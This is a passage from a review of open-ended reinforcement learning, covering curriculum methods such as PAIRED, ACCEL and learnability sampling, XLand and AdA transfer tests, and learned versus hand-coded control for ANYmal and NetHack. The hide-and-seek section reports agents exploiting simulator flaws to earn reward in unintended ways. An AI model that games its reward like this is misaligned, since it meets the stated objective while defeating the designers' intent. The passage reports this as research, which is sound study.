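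Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this approach unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. People specify what can vary, such as the positions of the blocks in a maze, and an algorithm chooses the settings to suit the agent's current abilities. Using regret to choose them is difficult because computing it requires the best policy for every level, and having those policies would make it unnecessary to train an agent.

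The PAIRED method estimates regret by comparing the learner with a rival agent. An adversary builds a maze by placing the learner, the goal and then the blocks one at a time. The learner and the rival each try the maze several times, and the estimated regret is the rival's best return minus the learner's average. Training rewards the adversary and the rival for increasing this difference, and the learner for reducing it. An impossible maze gives the adversary no reward because both agents fail.

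The adversary also benefits from keeping mazes fairly easy. If agents earn more reward for reaching the goal quickly, the rival might score 0.9 on a short maze and 0.6 on a long one. If the learner fails both, the short maze gives the adversary the larger reward. The adversary's best choice is therefore the easiest maze that the rival can solve and the learner cannot, and that maze gets harder as the learner improves.

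If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, and the adversary and the rival together form the best possible response to the learner, the learner's policy satisfies

$$\pi \in \arg\min_{\pi'} \max_{\theta} \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi')$$

Regret is the gap between an agent's reward on a level and the best achievable reward, and a minimax-regret policy makes the largest such gap as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that this policy solves every solvable level if some policy can do so and the rewards for success and failure are clearly separated. This makes regret a possible guard against an agent learning the wrong goal. However, the guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can build, and training several agents against each other may never reach an equilibrium.

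PAIRED's learners solved a human-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%, without having trained on either. Learners whose adversary minimised their return succeeded in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained on random levels solved neither maze.

### Finding and editing levels

Training the adversary is itself a hard reinforcement learning problem, since it must place many blocks before it receives a reward for the maze. Prioritized Level Replay, a method Jiang describes, needs no adversary. It generates random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and stores those with the highest estimates for further practice. It chooses which stored levels to replay based on these estimates and how long ago the agent last played each level, because an old estimate may no longer reflect what the agent can do. A later version, which trains the agent only on stored levels and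 uses new ones just to estimate regret, restores PAIRED's guarantee at equilibrium.

Random search still has to find each good level from scratch. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which makes small edits to stored levels and keeps the results if the agent's estimated regret is high. For example, it might start with an empty room and add a few blocks. ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so editing a useful level is likely to produce others.

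After training on small mazes, ACCEL's agents solved 53% of much larger ones, compared with 25% for Prioritized Level Replay. The other methods failed. Without being taught to, the successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, a standard way of escaping a maze by keeping one hand on the wall.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also tried ACCEL on POET's walkers. It generated terrains of similar difficulty on a single graphics processor, with a small fraction of POET's computation. ACCEL trains one walker for all terrains, while POET produces many specialists. ACCEL's walker succeeded 12% of the time on a varied set of extremely challenging terrains, compared with 1% for one trained with Prioritized Level Replay. It also had low success rates on six terrains modelled on ones that POET's specialists had solved, although each specialist had faced one fixed version of a terrain and ACCEL's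 walker faced a new random version each time. The single walker is more useful to someone who wants a robot that copes with unfamiliar ground, but POET's specialists may reach skills that a single walker cannot.

### Do these methods really measure regret?

Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL have no rival agent to compare with, so they estimate regret from the agent's own predictions. One common estimate, MaxMC, takes the agent's highest return so far on a level and subtracts the return it currently predicts. Another, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which outcomes exceeded the agent's predictions.

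In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two estimates of regret, MaxMC and positive value loss, in a simulated navigation task for wheeled robots. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly by how often the agent solved them, from never to always. MaxMC tended to be slightly higher on levels the agent solved more often, which is nearly the opposite of how regret should behave. Positive value loss was somewhat higher on levels the agent solved only some of the time, but it was so noisy that many mastered levels scored just as highly. Agents were therefore spending much of their training on levels they could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robots saw too little of their surroundings to predict their returns well.

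They proposed a simpler score, called learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, its learnability is

$$p(1-p)$$

The first factor is the chance that an attempt succeeds and so gives the agent something to learn from, and the second is how much room the agent has to improve. The score is zero for levels the agent always or never solves, and highest (0.25) for levels it solves half the time. In the example above, the winding maze scores 0.21 and the other two levels score zero.

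The Sampling for Learnability algorithm runs the agent on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability scores. By default, half the training levels come from this collection and half are new random ones. The algorithm refreshes the collection as the agent improves.

The robustness test ran each agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then again on the levels where it had done worst. In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success rates overall, but agents trained with Sampling for Learnability did better on their worst levels. With four robots, the existing regret-based methods did no better than training on random levels, and Sampling for Learnability outperformed them all. It also did best on the worst cases in the standard maze benchmark and in XLand-Minigrid, a set of varied grid-world tasks.

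Regret itself may still be a good guide despite these results. When Rutherford and colleagues restricted the single-robot task to solvable levels, $1-p$ closely approximated true regret, and agents trained with it did about as well as those trained for learnability. Without that restriction, $1-p$ performed poorly because it favoured impossible levels.

Learnability also has limitations. A solvable level that the agent has never solved has high regret but zero learnability, so the agent must first make progress on something easier. The score also assumes that levels are deterministic and end in success or failure. Randomness can therefore create the same noise trap as television static. If a door opened at random half the time, whatever the agent did, its level would always score 0.25.

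### Opponents as a curriculum

In a competition, the opponent is part of the environment, and it can improve without anyone redesigning the level. In self-play, agents train against copies of themselves, so their opponents are always about as good as they are.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated 3D arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them so that the other team could not move them. The seekers had to stay still at the start of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned 1 at each time step if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. No part of the reward concerned boxes or ramps,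 but the teams' strategies went through these phases:

| Games played (approximate) | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| Soon afterwards | Hiders move the ramps out of reach and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
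| Later | Hiders lock the boxes as well before the seekers can move |

Each new strategy created a problem for the other team. With OpenAI's default settings, the hiders learned to lock the ramps after about 132 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, which took 34 hours of heavily parallel computation. With much smaller training batches, the agents never reached that phase.

The researchers had expected the locked ramps to end the contest. Agents could ride boxes because the simulator let them move while standing on a box and holding it, which carried the box along. They found other flaws in the simulator too. Some hiders forced ramps out of the arena by exploiting how the simulator handled collisions. Some seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air. Before the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders sometimes took a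 box and kept running. All these tactics earned reward under the rules as written, though no designer would have asked for them.

Baker and colleagues then tested whether skills learned in hide-and-seek helped with other tasks by training the agents further on five new ones. They compared these agents with others that started from scratch or had first trained on a curiosity reward. Hide-and-seek helped with locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking several boxes in a required order, and placing boxes on marked spots. It gave no clear advantage over curiosity in remembering how many objects had moved in each direction, or in building a shelter around an object. The shelter result is surprising because hiders build shelters during the game. The researchers suggested that the agents' skills were too entangled for further training to reuse them easily.

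Self-play adjusts the opponent but leaves the arena unchanged. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MAESTRO, which uses regret to choose both together. It keeps a population of opponents and a separate collection of high-regret levels for each. The pairing matters because an opponent may be dangerous only in certain levels. One that ambushes from behind walls, for example, needs a level with walls. As training went on, MAESTRO's levels gained more walls in a laser tag game and sharper turns in a racing game.

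The same thesis also uses regret to find weaknesses in agents that have finished training. Its MADRID method divides a simulated football pitch into 160 cells for the ball's position, then makes small changes to the starting positions to find situations in which a trained team does much worse than a reference policy. It found weaknesses in TiZero, a leading football-playing agent, including mistakes involving the offside rule.

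## Do agents trained on open-ended task spaces cope with tasks they have never seen?

MADRID exposed TiZero's weaknesses in unusual situations, but the game was still football. In two studies, researchers at DeepMind set agents a harder test, which was to play games that had never appeared in their training. An attempt at such a held-out task is called zero-shot if the agent gets no practice on it first.

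### How XLand builds a task

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D playground. Each XLand task combines a world, a game and one or two co-players. The world is a walled area with platforms and ramps, scattered with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or returns an object or another player to its starting point.

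The game gives each player a goal, written as relations such as "near", "on", "see" and "hold". Relations joined by "and" form an option, and a goal can offer several options joined by "or". One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else to see the opponent. Let $\phi_{ij}(s)$ be 1 if relation $j$ of option $i$ is true in situation $s$, and 0 otherwise. The reward is then

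$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s)$$

A player earns a reward of 1 at each time step when every relation in at least one option is true. There are 900 time steps, which represent two minutes. Hide and seek needs only one relation per player, built from "see".

In XLand, the agent receives a first-person image and its own goal, but not its opponents' goals or its own reward, so it has to work out from the image whether it has succeeded. There are about 200 basic relations, and a goal can have three options of three relations each, which allows more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. Co-players add variety, because the best plan for reaching a sphere changes if another player carries it away.

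### A training mix that adapts

To avoid tasks that were too easy or too hard, Stooke and colleagues tested each candidate task by having the agent play it ten times and comparing the results with those of a control policy that acted at random. They used the task for training only if it met three conditions:

1. The agent rarely scored highly, so it had room to improve.
2. The agent usually beat the control policy, so its actions made a difference.
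3. The control policy scored poorly, so random behaviour was not enough.

In one example, the filter rejects a task if the agent scores above 450 out of 900 on any attempt, or if the control policy averages 5 or more.

Thresholds that suit a beginner can hold back a stronger agent, so the thresholds changed too. The researchers trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperformed another, they replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds. The training mix gradually shifted towards stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals with fewer options, although nobody had programmed it to.

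Training ran for five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous one, which also joined the pool of co-players. In the first two generations, agents earned reward for reaching a goal and then for undoing it. For example, an agent that had put a cube on the blue floor then had to get it off again. This encouraged agents to keep changing their surroundings, whereas the ordinary reward could discourage them from touching anything once they had reached their goal.

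### Measuring progress by percentiles

Mean reward is a poor measure of progress when games have very different maximum scores. Suppose the maximum scores on three games are 600, 60 and 60. An agent that scores 600, 0 and 0 averages 200, while one that scores 400, 50 and 50 averages only 167, even though it can play all three.

Dividing each score by the best possible one puts the games on the same scale, but an average of these normalised scores can still hide failures. An agent with perfect scores on 90 games and zero on the other 10 averages 0.90, while an agent that scores 0.88 on all 100 games averages less.

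Stooke and colleagues instead ranked each agent's normalised scores from worst to best and recorded the score at every percentile from 0 to 50. The tenth percentile, for example, is the score that an agent matches or exceeds on about 90% of games. One agent counted as better than another only if it did at least as well at every percentile and better at one or more. Leaving out the top half meant that excellent play on a minority of games could not make up for failure on the rest. Comparing agents on their worst game alone would have given every agent zero if even one game was impossible.

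Nobody knows the best possible score for most XLand games, so the researchers estimated it from the best mixture of agents they had already trained. A new agent can therefore score above 100% of this estimate.

The final agent's median normalised score on the test tasks was 112%, up from 79% after the second generation, and its tenth percentile was 82%, up from 23%. The adaptive task mix was important to this progress, since removing it in a separate experiment cut the tenth-percentile score by about 65%.

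The final agent earned some reward on 95% of test tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the rest and concluded that even a person could not do them. Most required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor. However, a task counted if the agent earned reward in just one of 900 time steps, so this result shows only that the agent did not fail completely on any feasible task.

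### Capture the Flag and other held-out games

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. The final agent averaged 585 out of a possible 900 points on them. In their version of Capture the Flag, the flags are cubes, and a player earns reward while both cubes are on its own base. The fourth-generation agent could reach its opponent's cube but often failed to find its way back to its base. The fifth-generation agent usually brought the cube back.

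In another task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a platform with no ramp, a layout that the training generator could not produce. In the reported run, the agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the platform, then froze the slab in place and used it as a ramp. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing could have been a general habit of disturbing things when the agent had no clear route, so this run alone doesn't show that the agent planned to build a ramp.

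The agent also coped when the researchers changed its goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. Across 500 tasks, it scored almost as well as it did when its memory was reset at the change. This is encouraging for steering, although each goal contained only one relation and the co-players did nothing.

Other hand-written tasks defeated the agent completely:

- **Crossing a chasm.** The agent needed to build a ramp across but fell in and could not get out. Its training worlds had never contained a place from which it could not escape.
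- **Building several ramps.** The agent sometimes managed one ramp but failed when it needed several to climb multiple floors.
- **Leading another player.** The co-player followed the agent, which could have earned reward by leading it to a particular floor. Discovering this would have required experimenting with the co-player's behaviour, and the agent didn't.

Further training fixed the last of these failures. The researchers trained the agent for another 100 million steps on each of a selection of the hand-written tasks and compared it with agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps. As a share of the 900-point maximum, the average scores were:

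| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the task | 9% |
| Final agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| Final agent after further training on the task | 77% |

Agents trained from scratch earned no reward on most of these tasks. The comparison excludes the billions of steps used to train the general agent, so it shows only the benefit to someone who already has that agent, not a saving in total training. The extra 100 million steps took 30 minutes in DeepMind's simulator. At XLand's normal speed, they would take about 154 days, far too long for a robot that has to adapt to an unfamiliar kitchen.

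### Learning across trials without changing the weights

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, tried to make adaptation much faster. They trained AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, with meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises many tasks in order to become good at learning new ones. Its policy is

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)$$

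where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $h_t$ is the history of what the agent has observed, done and earned. Training changes the weights. During a test they stay fixed, but the history grows and the agent's behaviour changes with it.

An episode consists of several trials of the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. During training, episodes had one to six trials, and rewards from all of them counted. Information the agent discovered in an early trial could increase its reward in later ones, so training encouraged it to learn how to find and use such information. Unlike the 2021 agent, AdA also receives its previous reward as an input.

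The researchers created XLand 2.0 to make experimentation necessary. It adds rules about how objects transform. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together, leaving a purple cube. The agent may see a rule in full, in part or not at all. In single-player training tasks, it may have to trigger up to four rules in sequence to produce the objects it needs for the goal. Tasks can also include irrelevant objects and dead-end rules that can make a task unsolvable, so triggering every rule is a bad strategy.

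In a held-out task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right combination of objects, and another destroys objects the agent needs. The agent cannot tell in advance which combination is right, and one-way drops and limited visibility make the objects harder to collect.

With only one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations and sometimes hit the dead end. When it did, the next trial restored the missing objects, and AdA still had the failed combination in memory. Once it had found the combination that made the cube, it collected those objects more directly in later trials. With eight trials, its final score was close to that of a version trained further on the held-out tasks.

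Bauer and colleagues call this behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration", a term that may suggest more planning than the evidence supports. AdA knows how many trials it will have, but its first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial or eight. There was no sign that it gave up early reward to learn more when it had later trials in which to use the information. The researchers suggest that this could be either the best strategy for these tasks or a limitation of the training.

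### The comparison with people

One hundred people played 30 hand-written tasks, after 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how the game worked. Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials, and AdA generally improved at least as steeply. AdA also had higher raw scores, but this advantage is harder to interpret because the people reported lag and the scoring scale came from further-trained copies of AdA.

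People and AdA also had different weaknesses. People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, in which the player must use one object to push two others together without touching them, but AdA could not. They failed a task that AdA could solve, which involved handling eight objects on a small plateau with all the rules visible, probably because it required precise control.

The "human timescale" in the paper's title refers to the time each player needed to adapt to a new task. Before that, AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play at the game's normal speed. The people had a lifetime of experience with objects, but only a short course in XLand.

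### What makes adaptation work

AdA's memory uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and can look up individual moments in its stored history. A basic recurrent network, which compresses the past into a running summary, failed to adapt in these tasks. Giving the recurrent network a way to look up past moments removed most of the difference between the two.

Bauer and colleagues then varied other parts of the training:

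| Factor | Comparison | Result on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer size | 6 million to 265 million parameters | Larger models scored higher, especially with more trials |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 time steps | Longer memories helped, especially with more trials |
| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool helped, and helped the larger model more |
| Variety of layouts | One empty room or 4,000 worlds | In the empty room, larger models eventually did worse; with varied worlds, they kept improving |
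| Choice of training tasks | Random, filtered, or chosen by estimated regret | Both adaptive methods beat random choice, and Prioritized Level Replay did best |

Larger models and longer memories helped most on the tasks where AdA was weakest. But larger models need more computation to run, and when total computation was held constant, performance peaked at about 57 million transformer parameters. The largest model also needed to start by imitating a smaller teacher. Without one, it did worse than a model less than a tenth of its size.

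Most of these comparisons used one training run per setting, although five repeated runs of one version gave similar results. The comparison between the empty room and varied worlds is less reliable because its agents also learned from different teachers.

Training with more trials also helped. When trained with at most six trials, AdA stopped improving after about 13 trials in tests. With up to 24 training trials and a longer memory, it kept adapting for more than half an hour.

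### What counts as unseen?

Suppose a fruit-sorting robot arm has practised with thousands of random arrangements of fruit. A new arrangement of the same fruit is a task it has never seen, but so is sorting fruit that is frozen to the plate. The arm could handle every new arrangement and still fail when the fruit is frozen.

AdA's 1,000 automatically generated test tasks used games and floor plans that had not appeared in training but came from the same generator. They tested whether AdA had memorised its training tasks, but were a weaker test of whether it could cope with a new kind of world.

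The hand-written tasks went further by requiring unusual combinations of familiar elements. Even so, hide and seek was partly familiar to the 2021 agent, because training had included games in which it had to see another player, though that player had some goal other than hiding. Capture the Flag also used familiar cubes, floors, gadgets and controls. Success in these games is good evidence that agents can recombine what they have learned, but neither study tested an agent in a world with different physics or with a different body.

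AdA's failure on Spacer Tool suggests how quickly performance can drop even within the same simulator. The task required using one object to move another, which was extremely rare in AdA's training tasks. Bauer and colleagues had a human expert control AdA's body in the first trial to show it what to do, but it still failed afterwards. They suggest that the task may have been too far from anything in training.

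Demonstrations worked better when AdA was already capable of the required behaviour. In one task, its goal was a yellow cube on the right, but it tended to head left towards a black cube, apparently because it had learned to prefer black cubes or objects on its left. After a demonstration of the correct route, it usually went to the yellow cube.

### Tests beyond XLand

In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) studied transfer in a two-dimensional physics world. Its levels contain circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, which can form anything from a walking robot to a pinball table. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. The agent controls every motor and thruster and receives exact information about every shape.

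They trained agents on random levels for 5 billion steps and tested them on hand-made ones. They chose training levels with Sampling for Learnability, because Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL had done no better than random selection in preliminary experiments. Zero-shot performance depended strongly on the size of the level:

- **Small levels:** the agent solved most of the held-out levels.
- **Medium levels:** it had a lower success rate but still solved several.
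- **Large levels:** its performance improved slowly and unevenly during training.

Matthews and colleagues suspect that random large levels are more often impossible, so the agent gets less useful experience. They also report that training the general agent further on a difficult level worked much better than training a new agent from scratch, and that in some cases the general agent learned levels that the new agents could not.

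The hand-made levels look very different to a person, and some recreate well-known problems such as landing a spacecraft. But the random generator could in principle have produced all of them. Kinetix therefore broadly tests transfer within one kind of world, and the results on large levels show that even this kind of transfer can be difficult.

A follow-up, *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), used Kinetix to study what happens when the training set keeps changing. An agent trained on ten separate pools of levels in succession, for 100 million steps each. The researchers varied the size of the pools from one level to 65,536. From results in Kinetix and another environment, they concluded that, overall, more variety helps skills transfer but makes it harder for the agent to keep learning as the training tasks change. Open-ended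 learning needs both, so a more varied level generator could improve transfer while hindering further learning.

Other researchers have adapted XLand. XLand-MiniGrid, one of the benchmarks for Sampling for Learnability, is a grid version that can run thousands of worlds at once on a single graphics processor. The version in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) hides both the goal and the rules, and gives the agent only one reward, at the end of a successful episode. The agent therefore has to discover what to do as well as how to do it, whereas AdA was given its goal.

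*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) uses the same grid world to train agents on goals they set for themselves, then tests them on goals chosen by the researchers. How an agent describes its own goals affects which behaviours it practises, and therefore how well prepared it is for the researchers' goals. For instance, an agent that defines its goals only by where objects end up may get little practice at triggering rules in the right order.

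A more demanding test holds out entire games, as Google DeepMind did with its later agent SIMA 2. In *IPR-1* (2025), researchers trained an agent on some games from a large collection and ran it on others without further training. What it had learned helped it generalise across structural features such as camera viewpoint, but hindered it on physical principles, an effect called negative transfer. The researchers had chosen training games that covered roughly the same physical mechanisms, controls and visual styles as the full collection, so even familiar kinds of physics did not transfer reliably to new games.

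## When does learned behaviour beat hand-coded behaviour?

If an agent's training doesn't prepare it for the task its users care about, an engineer can write the behaviour by hand. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether learned or hand-coded behaviour is better. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform systems built on human knowledge by a large margin.

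Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that most researchers work as if the available computation were fixed, so they improve their systems by adding what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile, computation gets cheaper, and methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, pull ahead. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search rather than human understanding of chess. The same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract.

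The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning moves human design to other parts of a system instead of eliminating it. Engineers built image-recognition networks around the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, because learning this from examples would take far more computation. People also choose the network's structure, assemble its training data and decide how to train it. Brooks wants any comparison to count everything a solution requires, including this human work and the energy the computers use.

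The two arguments are partly compatible. Sutton predicts which approach wins in the long run, while Brooks asks how much human design the winner still needed. A single contest cannot refute Sutton, since a learned method that loses may only need more computation. But it can show which approach is ahead on a given problem and how much of the "learned" system people wrote. Two such contests, in robot walking and the computer game NetHack, had opposite results.

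### Training a walking robot in simulation

Engineers traditionally divide the control of a legged robot into modules. One treats the robot as a point mass on weightless legs and calculates where the next foot should land. Another plans the foot's path, and a third makes the motors follow it. Each module needs tuning, which often takes months, and a new movement can require a new design.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, replaced these modules with one neural network. Their robot was ANYmal, a four-legged machine about the size of a medium dog, which weighs 32 kg. They trained it in simulation. The difficulty is that a simulator never matches the real robot exactly, and a policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors. They dealt with this in four steps:

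1. They simulated the robot's rigid parts with standard physics. Its motors contain springs and delays that are hard to describe in equations, so they trained a separate network to predict the motors' torque, using less than four minutes of data from the real robot.
2. They created 30 versions of the simulated robot. The masses of its parts varied by up to 15%, and its joints and centres of mass shifted by up to 2 cm. They also added noise to the sensor readings. A policy that works under all these conditions cannot rely on one exact set of values.
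3. They trained the policy to follow commands for speed and turning. Penalties for things such as high torque started small and grew during training, because large penalties at the start can teach a robot to stand still.
4. They copied the finished network to the real robot without further training.

The walking policy practised for nine simulated days, which took four hours on an ordinary computer with one graphics processor. Policies trained without the motor network, using either an idealised motor model or one that the researchers had tuned by hand for more than a week, could not take a step without falling.

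Hwangbo and colleagues then compared the learned policies with the best engineered controller for the same robot:

| Measure | Learned | Engineered |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in speed | 0.143 m/s | 0.231 m/s |
| Average error in turning rate | 0.174 rad/s | 0.278 rad/s |
| Average torque | 8.23 Nm | 11.7 Nm |
| Average mechanical power | 78.1 W | 97.3 W |
| Top speed | 1.5 m/s | 1.2 m/s |

The engineered controller's speed error was about 62% larger. One of its designers also co-wrote the 2019 study, so careless tuning probably doesn't explain the difference. However, the first four rows come from a test only 30 seconds long, and the top speed comes from a policy trained separately for running. A third policy learned to get up after a fall. It righted the robot from all nine positions the researchers tried, including one that was almost upside down.

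### Ground that nobody simulated

The 2019 tests mostly measured performance on the task the researchers had designed, with commands like those used in training. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) tested ANYmal in conditions its simulator could not reproduce. The simulated ground was always rigid and made of shapes such as hills and steps, while the real robot had to walk through mud, snow, rubble and running water.

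This controller had no camera, only readings from the joints and from a sensor that measures the body's motion. Direct reinforcement learning failed, so Lee and colleagues first trained a "teacher" policy with access to the exact shape of the ground and the forces on the feet, then trained a "student" to imitate it using only a recent history of readings that a real robot would have. The training terrain became harder as the policy improved. Like POET, the system searched for terrain of medium difficulty, but it trained one general walker instead of many specialists.

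Outdoors, the learned controller averaged 0.452 m/s on moss and 0.338 m/s on mud, compared with 0.199 and 0.197 m/s for an engineered one. These figures understate the difference because they exclude the periods when the engineered controller failed and a person put the robot back in a stable position. The learned controller never failed in these tests.

Lee and colleagues attached a 10 kg load to the robot, more than a fifth of its weight, although training had never included one. The learned controller could still climb steps up to 13.4 cm high, while the engineered controller could not climb any of the steps tested. Without the load, when a foot caught on a step, the learned controller lifted it much higher than usual on the next stride. Engineers usually program such reflexes and specify what triggers them. This reflex developed during training, and it also worked when the robot hit an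 obstacle with its shin.

The same controller drove two robots without a failure through four 60-minute missions in a round of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government competition for robots that explore underground spaces. It replaced an engineered controller the team had used before.

Later versions also used vision. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), ANYmal finished a 2.2 km mountain hike over wet rock and tree roots in 78 minutes without falling; a hiking planner suggested 76 minutes for a person. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that one learned controller handled every area of the course. Its training varied the robot's mass and ground friction, and included misleading maps so that the robot would not depend on its map when vision failed. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), the robot climbed onto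 a 0.9 m platform, and its skills also worked in more intricate scenes than those used in training.

These later demonstrations had no engineered controller for comparison, and the engineered controllers in the earlier tests date from 2020 or before. The case for learning on rough ground is therefore strong for that period, but these tests do not show how learned controllers compare with today's best engineered ones.

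Robustness also has limits. Lee and colleagues warn that their blind robot would walk off a cliff if told to, because it had learned to keep its balance on unfamiliar ground but had no way to judge whether it should go there. Unexpected damage to the robot is a separate problem, which other researchers have tackled by giving the robot a stored repertoire of gaits.

### NetHack and the success of hand-written rules

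In NetHack, a player explores a randomly generated dungeon of more than 50 levels, retrieves an amulet and returns to the surface. The game has hundreds of types of monsters and objects. Winning can take hundreds of thousands of moves, and a player who dies starts again in a new dungeon.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition open to both learned agents and hand-written programs. The organisers ranked entries by number of wins and then by median score, over 4,096 games per submission in the final phase. No entry won a game. Hand-written programs took the top three places. The best one's median score was nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category, and its highest score was about five times as high.

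Even this comparison overstates what learning achieved, because the winning "neural" entry, RAPH, used a trained network only for fighting and hand-written rules for exploring, eating and managing equipment. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports that hand-written programs outperformed neural approaches by more than a factor of four.

The overall winner, AutoAscend, was a set of hand-written strategies that could interrupt one another. If a monster appeared while it was exploring, it switched to fighting, and if its health became dangerously low, it switched to healing. It ate safe, fresh corpses until it was full, and otherwise ate stored rations when hungry. When it was about to faint, it prayed, unless it had prayed in the last 500 turns. A learning agent would have to discover the value of each rule from its own games, although the benefit of a meal may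 appear only much later.

Hambro and colleagues give several reasons for the result. Programmers could turn their knowledge of the game directly into strategies, but there was no established way to give a learning agent the information in NetHack's extensive player guides. Learning agents also struggled to find long-term strategies among so many possible actions, and to work out which earlier decisions led to a later success.

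The hand-written programs were still poor NetHack players. AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, only slightly above a beginner's, while winning human games average 6.98 million. An older program, BotHack, had won the game, but *LuckyMera* (2023) explains that BotHack relied mostly on an exploit that no longer works. A hand-written strategy can therefore fail abruptly when the game changes in a way the programmer did not expect.

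### Where NetHack stands in 2026

Piterbarg and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by recording AutoAscend's games, including which strategy it was using at each point, and training neural networks on the recordings. Combined with reinforcement learning and a better network design, this training raised the median score 25% above that of earlier fully neural agents trained through play. Larger networks and more data alone were not enough to match the best hand-written program. This shows that the computation they used was not enough, even when the networks learned from a hand-written program, but it doesn't disprove Sutton's claim about the long run.

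Researchers now often use large language models, whose training text includes writing about NetHack, to play the game. They usually measure progress with BALROG, a set of game tests for language models. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, BALROG takes the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level an agent reaches and converts them into the chance that a human player who got that far would win. A score of 25% does not mean that the agent wins a quarter of its games. An agent that rushes into the depths unprepared may have a worse chance of winning than a person at the same level.

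Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, tested how much hand-written code helps such models. They wrote 78 skills, such as exploring a level or escaping from danger, and let 14 language models choose among individual game commands, skills or both. The averages were:

| Available actions | Progress | Deepest level | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game commands only | 0.69% | 1.19 | $4.35 |
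| Skills only | 1.98% | 2.88 | $0.59 |
| Both | 1.88% | 2.79 | $1.36 |

Skills nearly tripled progress and cut the cost by 86%. When Cupiał and colleagues trained two smaller models with reinforcement learning, the average gain in dungeon depth was also 7.2 times as large with skills as with game commands alone. But even GPT-5, the strongest model in their first comparison, was still far from winning, and newer models have since surpassed it.

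*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took a more general approach. It gave coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, a complete log of the game that they could search with code. Its best single game scored 25.7% on the BALROG measure, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published game. When an agent played the same dungeon five times and kept its log, its best attempt scored 40.8%, with the advantage of knowing the dungeon. Both *PRO-LONG* scores are best results rather than averages.

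The general method's success fits Sutton's prediction better than the 2021 competition did. However, much of the language models' knowledge of NetHack probably comes from what people wrote about it. Human knowledge still enters the system, but through training text instead of hand-written rules, much as Brooks would expect. The BALROG percentages are also not comparable with the 2021 scores, so they cannot show whether these agents would beat AutoAscend, or by how much.

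### What people still write by hand

The ANYmal studies show how much human design remains in a learned system:

| Part of the system | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|
| Simulator | The physics, the robot's dimensions and how far its properties could vary |
| Actions | Target positions for the joints in 2019; a ready-made stepping motion for the network to adjust in 2020 |
| Reward | Terms for following commands, limiting torque and moving smoothly |
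| Training sequence | Types of terrain, the desired level of difficulty and how quickly penalties grew |
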